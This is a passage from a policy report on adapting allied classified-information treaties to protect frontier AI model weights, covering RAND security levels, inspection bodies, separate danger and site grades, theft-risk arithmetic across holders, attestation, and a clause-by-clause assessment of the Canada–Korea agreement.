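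### Contracts, licences and a new definition

A government can also meet the ownership condition by paying for a model. If the Pentagon commissions a version with extra training on naval data, the company has produced that version for the government, and officials can classify its weights. Under the 2009 order, a contractor that believes something it created needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

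The commercial version has most of the naval version's abilities, so a thief could steal it from a commercial data centre instead of breaking into the naval version's guarded vault. The contract could require the company to guard every copy equally well, but the company might refuse or charge a great deal.

An export licence can cover weights that no government has paid for. Just Security points out that an adversary who obtained them could run the model, modify it or study it to build a competitor. A licence could let an American company send weights to Japan on condition that the data centre there met certain standards. However, the licence would bind the exporter without committing Japan's government to anything.

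Two states could instead widen the treaty's definition to cover "designated weights", meaning the weights of any model that either state has named in writing, whoever owns it. Canada's treaties already widen the definition in a similar way, by treating PROTECTED information as classified although Canada doesn't classify it.

There are also precedents for protecting private property by treaty. A 1960 NATO agreement requires allies to safeguard the secrecy of an invention in a patent application if another ally has ordered secrecy for defence reasons. A second agreement, NATO (1970), covers companies' technical information that governments pass to each other for defence purposes, and provides for protecting the owners' rights. It is still in use, and Finland joined it in 2024.

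| Route | Weights it could reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Those the US government owns or controls, or that someone made for it | A company's own copies |
| Atomic Energy Act | Those that reveal nuclear weapons information | Every other danger |
| Invention secrecy | Those in a patent application | Companies have little reason to file one |
| Government contract | Those of the version the government buys | The commercial version |
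| Export licence | Those that a company sends abroad | The ally promises nothing |
| New treaty definition | Those that either state designates | A treaty doesn't bind the company by itself |

The last gap may matter less than it seems, because a company that wants to run its model in an allied state's data centre has good reason to ask its government to designate the weights. The other state would then have a duty to help protect them. The government needs a power to classify private weights only if the company is unwilling, for example because it wants to send them abroad without restrictions. Two states could therefore start with a new definition and rely on the owner's consent, and leave compulsory classification to their legislatures.

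### Which bodies could guard the weights?

The states would also have to name authorities. Both the United States and Britain have three kinds of candidate: an institute that tests AI models, an agency that specialises in signals intelligence and computer security, and an office that checks defence contractors.

| Body | Technical skill | Power to inspect an AI company | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
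| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Evaluates models | Relies on companies' cooperation | Part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business |
| US National Security Agency | Knows how states break into networks | Limited outside government systems | May want the models for its own work |
| US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Knows sites, staff and contractors, but isn't an AI specialist | Strong, but only over companies in the classified contracting system | Part of the Pentagon, which buys AI |
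| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and their safeguards | Relies on companies' cooperation | Part of the science ministry, which wants AI investment |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Knows network security and encryption | Mostly advises private companies | Part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, which may want the models too |
| UK Industry Security Assurance Centre | Knows defence suppliers' sites | Covers companies with a sponsor for classified work | Serves the defence ministry's buyers |

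None of them is strong in all three columns. The institutes know most about what a model can do, but testing a model's knowledge of biology is very different from inspecting a building's security. The contractor inspectors know how to inspect buildings but know less about models. The signals-intelligence agencies probably understand the likely thieves best, though a foreign company might hesitate to let a spy agency into its data centre.

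*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective system needs institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

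Capacity is a problem for the AI institutes. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish on time. Guarding weights would also require enough staff and tools, although Khan counts only about five frontier developers, which seems a manageable number for a well-funded inspectorate.

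The other three elements depend on the legal basis. Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible systems:

| | Law for high-risk developers | Condition of selling to the US government | Industry certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An extension of the existing approval system for cloud services | A body run by industry and other interested groups |
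| Requirements | Include protection against foreign states | Vary with the sensitivity of the use | Controls based on industry practice |
| Verification | Government inspections and test attacks | Outside auditors and regular scans | Outside auditors and regular scans |
| Enforcement | Penalties and suspension of operations | Loss of approval | Loss of the certificate |

The first system would give an ally the most assurance because it covers every high-risk developer, but it needs an act of Congress and would cost companies the most. The second could begin with guidance from the White House budget office, and it suits the contract route. No government backs the third, so an ally would have nobody to hold to a promise, but a national security authority could still use the certificate as evidence.

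States could sensibly divide the work among existing bodies. The Pentagon's policy office, which is already the US national security authority, could be accountable to allies. The US National Security Agency could write the security requirements, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency could inspect the sites, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assess the models. In Britain, the Cabinet Office could be accountable for a similar group of bodies. The inspection agencies would need to hire people who understand AI data centres, and would need a law or contract that gives them access to the sites.

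Getting these offices to cooperate may be harder than choosing them. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reports that national security officials competed with the Commerce Department, and with aides sympathetic to the industry, for influence over the June 2026 executive order on AI. The dispute delayed the order, even though the order didn't set up a compulsory system.

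### RAND's five security levels

An equivalence table needs levels to match. The best-known scale for guarding weights comes from another RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). It grades a developer's security by the most capable attacker that it could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
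| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

The report roughly estimated that these attackers ranged from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. It judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need government help to do so. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) similarly warned that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take "a level of security never seen before".

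The levels date from 2024, and attackers now have much better AI tools. A network that could have held off a criminal group then might not today. The definitions still work because each level is defined by the attackers it should hold off, but an authority would have to update each level's list of measures often.

Later schemes have mostly built on this idea. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to describe the protections it recommended. That same year, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 tier, which it had defined in 2023, with security measures aimed at stopping most non-state attackers. Companies usually base their tiers on a model's abilities. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company applies stricter protections.

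Setting tiers of protection by test results makes sense inside one company, which chooses both the tests and the protections. It doesn't give governments a common scale, because two companies may use different tests and reach their third tier at different points.

### The classified threshold

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the US National Security Agency sets the threshold of results at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access.

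The threshold measures only one kind of danger, hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall below it. The order also sets no standard for how a company guards its own weights. Its rules on cybersecurity and insiders apply to the access the government receives, and it expressly avoids creating a licensing system.

Outsiders can't tell which models are covered. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

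Secrecy is less of a problem between governments. Because the benchmark is classified, the United States could share it with Britain under their existing agreement, and British officials could check whether they would set the same threshold. This would be a modest first use of these treaties for AI, and it wouldn't require moving any weights.

### What the law already requires

European law comes closer to a duty to guard weights. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, asks each company to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is similar to RAND's approach, but each company sets its own security goal.

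California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering several topics, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, but it sets no minimum standard. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law's category for stolen weights covers only thefts that result in death or injury. That category wouldn't require a company to tell the state that a spy had copied its model if no one was hurt.

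New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Khan notes that the state laws, the EU code and companies' voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. If an American authority told an ally that a company "complies with the law", the ally couldn't tell from that alone how well the company guards its weights.

### A draft table and where it breaks

Suppose Britain and Japan tried to write an equivalence table for weights. The grades below are invented, and the last column uses RAND's levels for the place that holds the weights:

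| Harm if someone steals the weights | British grade | Japanese grade | Lowest security level for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to national security | B1 | J1 | SL3 |
| Serious damage | B2 | J2 | SL4 |
| Exceptionally grave damage | B3 | J3 | SL5 |

The table looks much like Canada's with Korea, but it runs into trouble as soon as the states use it.

Suppose a British company sends its model Tamar to a data centre in Osaka. Britain tests models only for hacking, as the American benchmark does, and gives Tamar a B1. Japan also tests for biological weapons and would have given it a J3. According to the table, Japan need only guard Tamar at SL3, although its own scientists think a theft could be catastrophic. Japan could guard it better, but it would have to pay for security that Britain considers unnecessary. The states could fix this by agreeing on the tests first, but they would have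 to compare methods that both may want to keep secret.

Six months after delivery, researchers find that Tamar is far better at hacking when it works with a new set of software tools. Britain raises the model's grade to B2, even though its weights haven't changed. Japan must now move Tamar to an SL4 site, upgrade the Osaka site or delete the file. Paper secrets can also turn out to be more sensitive than officials thought, but new tools and techniques could make this happen often with AI models.

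The bottom row may be impossible to use. If nobody has an SL5 site, neither state can hold the other's B3 or J3 models without breaking the agreement. That might be right, because it would keep the most dangerous weights in their home country. But the home site wouldn't reach SL5 either, and a government under pressure to share might give the model a lower grade.

Finally, companies make new models from old ones. A compressed copy of Tamar would need the same grade as the original. A much smaller model trained on Tamar's answers is harder to grade, since it contains none of the original weights but may have some of Tamar's dangerous skills. Under the American order on classification, material that restates a secret or generates it "in new form" must carry the secret's markings. Officials would have to decide whether a model's answers, which paying customers can also see, count as part of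 the secret.

### Two scales instead of one

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the two states keep separate scales for how dangerous a model is and how well a site guards it. Let d be the model's danger grade, g the site's security level, and m(d) the lowest security level that the states accept for that grade. The site may hold the weights only if:

g ≥ m(d)

The draft table sets a minimum site level of 3 for grade 1, 4 for grade 2 and 5 for grade 3. When Britain raises Tamar from grade 1 to grade 2, the Osaka site stays at level 3, which is now below the minimum. The inspectors' findings are still correct, and the two governments know exactly what has to change.

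The existing treaties already make a roughly similar distinction between how sensitive something is and how well a site can protect it. A drawing has a classification level, and a factory has a clearance up to a certain level. Companies' AI tiers tend to combine the two, so "a level 3 model" can mean that the model is fairly dangerous, that the company guards it fairly well, or both.

Separate scales would also suit the bodies that might do the grading, since an AI institute could grade the model and security inspectors could grade the building. Britain and Japan could disagree about how dangerous Tamar is and still agree that the Osaka site is SL3. The danger scale would need updating whenever models improved, but the site scale could stay fairly stable.

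### How long would the weights need protection?

These treaties are slow by the standards of AI. The Canada Treaty Series records 191 days between the signing of Canada's agreement with Japan and its entry into force. The Government of Canada's *Agreement Between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2026) took much longer:

| Canada's agreement with | Signed | In force | Days |
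|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25 February 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 107 |
| Portugal | 16 September 2025 | 21 March 2026 | 186 |
| Japan | 8 July 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 191 |
| Ukraine | 3 December 2024 | 7 April 2026 | 490 |

These figures leave out the negotiations, which can take years.

In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were roughly three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If two states had signed a treaty about one particular model on the day of its release, and the treaty had taken as long to enter into force as any of these four, a downloadable model might have matched the protected one before the treaty took effect.

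States should therefore sign the treaty first, without naming any models in it. Officials could add each model later by written notice, much as they already assign a classification level to a new document without amending the treaty. Domestic rules would need similar flexibility. Mark and Scher estimate that a US agency can need more than 200 days to get approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions, though Congress could exempt AI rules from this requirement.

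Weights may need protection for longer than the three months between a model's release and the arrival of a downloadable model that matches it, because the company may have used the model internally for months before releasing it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of these unreleased models would do the most harm. If a company used a model internally for four months before release, and a downloadable model matched it three months after release, the company's weights would need protection for at least seven months.

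The gap could also widen. The Daily Signal reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was considering extending its framework to open models. If governments restricted their release, a closed model's weights would stay valuable longer.

Some weights should stay secret long after better models are freely available. If a navy trained a model on its war plans, a thief might extract some of them from the weights ten years later. A stolen copy could also help an enemy find attacks that work on a newer model from the same family. Under the 2009 order, officials normally set a declassification date within 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Those periods seem reasonable for a model that contains military secrets but are probably far too long for an ordinary commercial model.

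The order also lets officials declassify information when a particular event happens. For a commercial model, that event could be the release of a downloadable model that does at least as well on the classified benchmark. The EU's code of practice similarly exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is available to download. A treaty would need a broader test than the American benchmark, because a downloadable model could match Tamar at hacking and still be much worse at biology. After declassification, the ally would no longer have to treat the weights as a state secret, though the company could still guard them as a trade secret.

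The data centre would need strong security for much longer than any one model would, because the company would probably have sent Tamar's successor to Osaka by the time Tamar's weights lost their value.

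## Would the protection pledge and the vouching for companies hold for model weights?

Suppose Britain and Japan have extended their treaty to cover designated weights and have named the authorities that will guard them. The weights of Tamar, a British model, are now in a company's data centre in Osaka. The two governments still have to settle how well Japan must protect the weights, and whether Britain can rely on Japan's assurance that the company meets that standard.

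### If the receiving state has no rules of its own

The own-information standard requires Japan to guard Tamar at least as well as its own information at the matching classification level. This is a real duty for paper secrets, because every state has rules for its own files, but for weights the duty depends on what the treaty compares Tamar to.

One possible comparison is with the weights of Japanese AI developers. If Japan sets no binding rules for how those developers guard their models, then the protection Japan gives its own information, R(M), is zero, and Japan can keep its pledge by doing nothing. The operator in Osaka could put Tamar on an ordinary server connected to the internet, and Britain would have no grounds to complain under the pledge.

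The treaty could instead match Tamar to a Japanese classification level such as GOKUHI. Japan would then have to protect it with cleared staff, guarded rooms and approved networks. This is far better than nothing, but officials wrote such rules mainly for documents. The rules may not limit how much data can leave a building in an hour, which matters a lot when the secret is one very large file.

The United States has a similar gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that the country has no agreed set of safeguards for each level of AI risk and that developers police themselves. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that the White House has been working privately with the companies on safety measures, and that lawmakers have criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". An ally that sent weights to the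 United States under the own-information standard would struggle to find out what protection it was entitled to.

A state with no frontier developer also has less self-interest than usual in meeting the standard, because it has no weights of its own at risk.

### Writing the measures down

The originator's standard would make Japan protect Tamar about as well as Britain does only if Britain has binding security rules for its developers. If Britain, like Japan, has none, the originator's standard is as empty as the recipient's. Tamar may be very secure in Britain, but only because its developer chose to make it so. The developer's security practices would not be written into British law, so Japanese officials could not look there to learn what protection they had to match.

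Matching the company's own security may not be enough. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no AI company had reached SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. A later commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. A Japanese data centre at that level would still be vulnerable to foreign intelligence services.

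Both pledges therefore need a written list of measures that sets a minimum level of protection, F. Japan would owe Tamar the higher of R(M) and F, so a state with no rules would still owe F, and a state with strict rules couldn't drop to F. Canada and Korea could add such a list without amending their treaty, because Article 5(2) of the text in the Canada Treaty Series already lets them agree on additional security requirements in writing.

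The governments could draw on existing documents. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company's summary of the RAND report it helped write, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights, which could serve as a checklist. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the EU's code of practice into its own framework, though some sections are placeholders.

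The most detailed list of security measures is for the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only software the organisation has tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single building. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and nobody may enter the secure area alone. The draft also limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

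Such a cap is simple enough for a treaty annex, and it would slow even a thief who had defeated every other defence. Suppose Tamar's weights fill one terabyte, which is a million megabytes, and the cap is 0.1 megabytes a second. A thief who used the whole connection would need 116 days to copy the weights out. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut this to 29 days, which still gives the guards time to notice. Plain text takes about six bytes a word, so the enclave could still send out more than 15,000 words of answers every second.

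The draft cuts the whole SL5 network off from outside networks, which seriously limits commercial use. That might suit a Japanese ministry that runs Tamar on its own premises, but the two governments would need a different list for a data centre that sells Tamar's answers to thousands of businesses over the internet.

They would also need to keep the list up to date. Mitch and colleagues describe an American chemical plant security programme whose cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without a review. They also report a common criticism that detailed rules lead companies to tick the boxes and stop thinking about security. A sensible annex would state the goal (for example, stopping the ordinary operations of a leading state hacking agency), list the measures currently thought necessary, and expire unless officials renewed it every six months or so.

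### Can a government vouch for an AI company?

Japan would also have to assure Britain that the operator in Osaka is following the list. Security assurances rely on a government being able to do without a company that fails. If Korea withdraws the clearance of Saebom, the invented machine shop in Changwon, another Korean firm can probably machine the radar housings. Governments have less choice in AI. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, note that only a handful of companies can do the most advanced work, and see no prospect of public institutions matching those companies. A government that uses a company's models for its own defence may hesitate to tell an ally that the company is careless. It might be just as reluctant to report the only local data centre big enough to run Tamar.

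The inspectors may also lack the skill to tell whether the software in an enclave is the approved version. Mitch and colleagues found that the US health department's investigative staff for medical privacy fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while the number of incidents rose sharply. Automated tools don't fully solve the problem. Some scanners that check companies handling payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

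An authority short of inspectors will be tempted to let companies certify themselves. The Pentagon let its contractors certify their own computer security. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that contractors didn't consistently apply the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords.

AI companies also recruit from all over the world, so a company that excluded foreigners would lose some of its best people, and clearing all its foreign staff could take years. Zelikow and colleagues think that this international talent will help with defence only if enough of the staff believe the work makes many countries safer.

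Fairly few people may need clearing, though. Most of a developer's staff can work with a model without being able to copy its weights. Thiergart and colleagues let only people in the highest of five vetting tiers enter the secure area without an escort. They describe their tiers as the best approximation of government vetting that private companies can manage, and ask whether that is good enough against foreign states. A security agreement could help because it already provides for government clearances. Britain and Japan could clear a few dozen custodians each and leave the rest of the staff to the companies.

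Cloud hosting adds more companies to vouch for. Fireworks, an American AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines and, through it, ran their own program on those machines. They obtained datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, had to warn its own customers. Greig doesn't mention stolen model weights, but an assurance about Fireworks alone would have left out the cloud provider used in the second attack.

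Under the treaty between Canada and Korea, the cloud provider would count as a subcontractor and need its own clearance. Finding every such provider is difficult because a host may add one without telling anyone abroad.

A data centre may also change much more between inspections than a radar factory, because its operator can replace chips, add a building and update software many times. Japan could truthfully report that the site passed in March even if the operator had moved Tamar to new machines in April. An assurance for weights should therefore cover a named set of machines and lapse when the operator makes a major change to them. The operator could also send security data to the Japanese authority continuously, so that inspectors would know when to return.

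### The case for still relying on the home government

British inspectors would not necessarily do better alone, because only the home government can have the legal power to make the operator open a room or hand over its logs, as at Saebom's plant.

The June 2026 cut-off showed how much control a government can have over a company on its territory. Zelikow and colleagues read the Defense Production Act as allowing the president to compel companies to join a defence partnership, although they advise against relying on blunt coercion.

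It makes sense, then, for Japan to keep the job of inspecting the site. But when it gives Britain its assurance, it should also report which machines hold the weights, which other companies can access them, and when someone with the right technical skills last tested the defences.

### Why a stolen model is worse than a lost document

A stolen document usually gives a thief only part of what they want. With the drawings of a radar housing, they still have to find the right metal, machine it and build the rest of the radar. Stealing Tamar's weights gives them the whole model, which they can use as soon as they find enough suitable chips. They can also remove its safeguards, copy it or publish it.

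The owner also has fewer ways to limit the damage. Britain can't change the copy of Tamar that a thief already has, and refusing to send Japan more models wouldn't recover that copy.

The need for chips limits the harm that some thieves could do. A criminal group might manage to run a few copies of Tamar, whereas a large state could run thousands. But the hostile states that Britain worries about most are also the ones most likely to have the chips.

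### How the risk grows with each holder

Because one theft is enough, the number of places that hold the weights matters. If each holder faces its own yearly risk of theft, p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here is an illustration with invented risks. The last column assumes that the weights need protection for only seven months, because a downloadable model then catches up:

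| Who holds the weights | Chance of a theft in one year | In seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with a yearly risk of 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Four holders at 5% each | about 19% | 11% |
| Three holders at 5% and one at 20% | about 31% | 20% |

Sharing with three equally careful allies nearly quadruples the risk. If one of the four holders is careless, it accounts for much of the total. Reducing that holder's risk to 5% would cut the combined yearly risk from 31% to 19%, whereas taking the weights away from one of the careful holders would only cut it to 28%. States that share weights should therefore address the weakest site first.

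The calculation assumes that every holder has a complete copy, that the risks stay constant through the year, and that thefts from different holders are independent. The last assumption is doubtful. If all four use the same faulty software, one attack might succeed everywhere. Thefts would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower than the table shows, though never lower than the risk at the weakest site. Sharing can also raise the risk, since each transfer and each visiting engineer gives a thief another opportunity.

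The table leaves out the benefits. An ally might use Tamar to find security flaws in its power grid before an enemy does, and that could be worth a higher risk of theft.

### Nuclear and cryptographic secrets

Allies have shared secrets at least as dangerous as model weights, so these figures don't by themselves show that a state should never let its best weights leave the country. Britain and the United States worked closely on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress cut off most of the cooperation in 1946, and the two governments restored it with a special agreement in 1958. The Five Eyes countries have shared codebreaking methods for even longer.

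These exchanges had their own agreements in addition to a general security of information agreement, with far fewer recipients and more specialised controls. Zelikow and colleagues describe how hard it was to decide whom to include. The question reached the highest levels of government between 1942 and 1963, and France and West Germany were the most difficult cases after Britain. The Eisenhower administration moved towards more sharing, but the Kennedy administration retreated from it.

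Vouching has also failed badly in the past. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos as part of the British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance about him, and he gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Weights are harder to share than bomb designs or encryption keys. A country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to process it. Governments change their encryption keys regularly, so a thief who steals one can usually read only a limited set of messages. Once somebody has an unencrypted copy of the weights, the owner has no similar way to limit the damage.

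Zelikow and colleagues think the arms-control precedents are a poor template for frontier AI, partly because companies control it, whereas governments controlled the bomb. They would build on the partnership between the British and American AI institutes, but warn against extending it automatically to all of the Five Eyes.

Nuclear sharing may still be a useful model. The United States has long kept nuclear bombs at bases in allied European countries under American guard, so the host country gets some of the benefit without taking custody. Britain could similarly rent a locked section of the Osaka data centre and staff it with people it has cleared itself.

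### Copying, destruction, third parties and loss

The treaties' handling rules are written for secrets that are rarely copied or moved, but a model's weights are copied routinely while it is in use. Suppose the Osaka data centre runs 200 copies of Tamar, each spread over 16 chips. Whenever a machine fails, the system loads the weights again on another one. Article 8(1) of the Canada–Korea agreement forbids reproduction without the originating state's written consent. Read strictly, a clause like this would require written consent from London for each reload, at any hour.

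The looser rule in Canada's agreement with Japan, also in the Canada Treaty Series, is easier to follow but gives the owner little control. A better rule for weights would allow any number of copies inside a named enclave and none outside it. It should also cover altered copies, such as a compressed version or one a Japanese company has trained further.

If Tamar is always encrypted in storage, the operator can make every stored copy unreadable at once by destroying the key. This would satisfy the Japanese agreement's requirement that destroyed information cannot be reconstructed. But Britain cannot confirm that nobody made an unencrypted copy earlier. For the same reason, the clause that makes a Korean contractor return information at the end of its work is useless.

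The third-party rule would stop Japan from giving the weights to another country, but that country could still learn a lot from the model's answers. In distillation, a company collects a large number of answers from one model and uses them to train another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA say Chinese AI companies are doing this to American models. A customer in a third country could try the same with Tamar without access to the weights.

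Treating every answer as a secret would make the model impossible to sell. Britain could instead use its right to set written limits. It might require the Osaka operator to check who its customers are, watch for suspicious bulk requests and forbid anyone to train a competing model on the answers.

The loss clause has a weak trigger, but its definition of compromise is helpful. Under the Canada–Korea text, a compromise includes unauthorised access and use as well as disclosure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, reportedly on the day the model's limited release began. If something similar happened to a designated model in Korea, Korea would probably have to report it even if the weights had never left the building.

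This clause is weak because it applies only once Korea becomes aware of a possible loss, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The agreement should therefore list events that count as a possible loss even if nobody can explain them, such as an unusual flow of data out of the enclave or a gap in its access logs. It should also replace "immediately" with a number of hours and let the originating state see the logs.

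### Four additional safeguards

Written measures help only if someone can check them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can set limits on companies' frontier AI development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways for states to verify rules on AI, along with many unsolved technical problems. It also raises a concern about leaks, since an inspector may see company secrets unrelated to the inspection.

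Most research on verifying AI agreements is about rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests reading it as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. Allies have an easier task. For example, British inspectors at a data center in Osaka would be checking on a British model, so they could learn few new secrets from it, although the operator might have to screen off other customers' machines.

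States could introduce joint inspection sooner than any other safeguard. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access to a data centre can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* recommends placing independent examiners inside AI companies, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. If a Japanese inspector with legal powers worked in Osaka alongside a British engineer who knew how Tamar should run, they would see changes as they happened.

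Britain could eventually check some of this from a distance through remote attestation, in which a chip measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with a secret key locked inside the chip. Britain could send Tamar to Osaka encrypted, check each chip's signed report and release the decryption key only to chips running approved software. If it lost confidence in the site, it could refuse to release the key the next time the machines started. This would give the right of recall some practical force, which it lacks for ordinary electronic files.

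Current chips can't yet be trusted that much. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a separate processor in the same machine, and that manufacturers don't design their commercial protections to withstand physical attacks. Whoever runs the Osaka site has physical access to the chips, and if they extracted a chip's secret key, they could forge its reports. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. They thought in 2024 that researchers could develop and test a tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in under two years, but building better security into the chips themselves takes longer.

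The last option is to give the ally access while the weights stay in the originating state. This adds no new holder, so in the illustration above the risk stays at 5%. Belfield's proposed joint project between the United States and its allies has a similar advantage, because it would concentrate frontier model training at a few heavily guarded sites.

This makes the ally dependent on the state that holds the weights. Just before NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington deciding which allies could use the most capable cyber models while Europe grew tired of waiting. An ally may also be unwilling to send its military secrets to a foreign data centre for a model to read. A treaty could reduce the dependence by guaranteeing a notice period before any cut-off, but in an emergency the state that holds the weights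 could still switch off the model.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Main weakness | When states could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technical measures | Gives both pledges a definite content | Go out of date, and still need checking | Now for simpler measures, around 2028 or 2029 for SL5 |
| Joint inspection | Lets the originating state see the site for itself | Needs the receiving state's consent and scarce experts | Now |
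| Technical proof | Shows what each chip is running, without a visit | Whoever holds the chips may be able to tamper with them | Partly now, but not yet reliable against states |
| Access without the weights | Creates no extra copy to steal | The ally can lose access overnight | Now |

For most commercial models, giving allies access without sending the weights seems the best place to start, since many allies mainly want the model's answers. A state should probably send the weights only when the ally has a strong reason to run the model on its own soil, such as needing to feed it military secrets. In that case, the first three safeguards work much better together than separately.

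### Clause by clause

The table uses the Canada–Korea text unless it names another.

| Clause | Verdict for weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of classified information | Usable if it adds designated weights | Most weights belong to companies, and no government has classified them |
| No duty to share | Usable as written | A state can sign without promising to send any model |
| Named authorities | Usable if they include a body with AI expertise | The usual inspectors know buildings better than models |
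| Equivalence table | Usable if it grades models and sites separately | A model can become more dangerous while its site stays the same |
| Own-information standard | Usable if it adds a written minimum | A state with no rules for its own developers could comply by doing nothing |
| Originator's standard (Japan–Korea) | Usable if the measures are written down | The receiving state can't match protection that it can't look up |
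| Protection subject to national law (Canada–Japan) | Usable if the receiving state gives notice before a law changes | The owner needs time to withdraw the weights |
| Permitted purpose and written limits | Usable as written | The owner can restrict the model to one site and forbid further training |
| Need-to-know and clearances | Usable if they apply to the weights and not to the answers | Customers can't all hold clearances |
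| Transmission by approved courier | Usable as written | A courier can carry encrypted drives, which also suits the SL5 draft |
| Consent for every copy | Unsuitable | A running model copies its weights constantly |
| Destruction | Usable if it covers encryption keys and altered copies | Deleting one file may leave others |
| Return by the contractor | Unsuitable | Sending back a file doesn't remove it from the contractor's machines |
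| Facility clearance and periodic inspection | Usable if the clearance names the machines and lapses after major changes | A data centre can change completely between visits |
| Security assurance | Usable if it reports faults, test dates and cloud providers | A level and an expiry date hide most of the risk |
| Evaluation visits by joint decision | Usable if the states agree to regular visits in advance | Negotiating each visit takes too long |
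| Third-party rule | Usable if it adds limits on the bulk collection of answers | A rival can learn from the answers without the weights |
| Exemption for cleared foreigners and companies | Usable if the originating state approves a list of names | One person with access could take the whole model |
| Loss reporting | Usable if it adds a deadline, automatic triggers and access to logs | A copied file leaves nothing missing |
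| Each state pays its own costs | Usable if the developer can pay for the site | The receiving state may refuse to fund a costly site for a foreign company |
| Implementing arrangements | Usable as written | Officials can update technical measures without a new treaty |
| Disputes by consultation | Usable if the owner can suspend use of the model during the talks | A thief won't wait for the talks to finish |
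| Review every five years | Unsuitable | Several generations of models could come and go between reviews |
| Protection after termination | Usable as written | The weights stay dangerous whether or not the treaty is in force |
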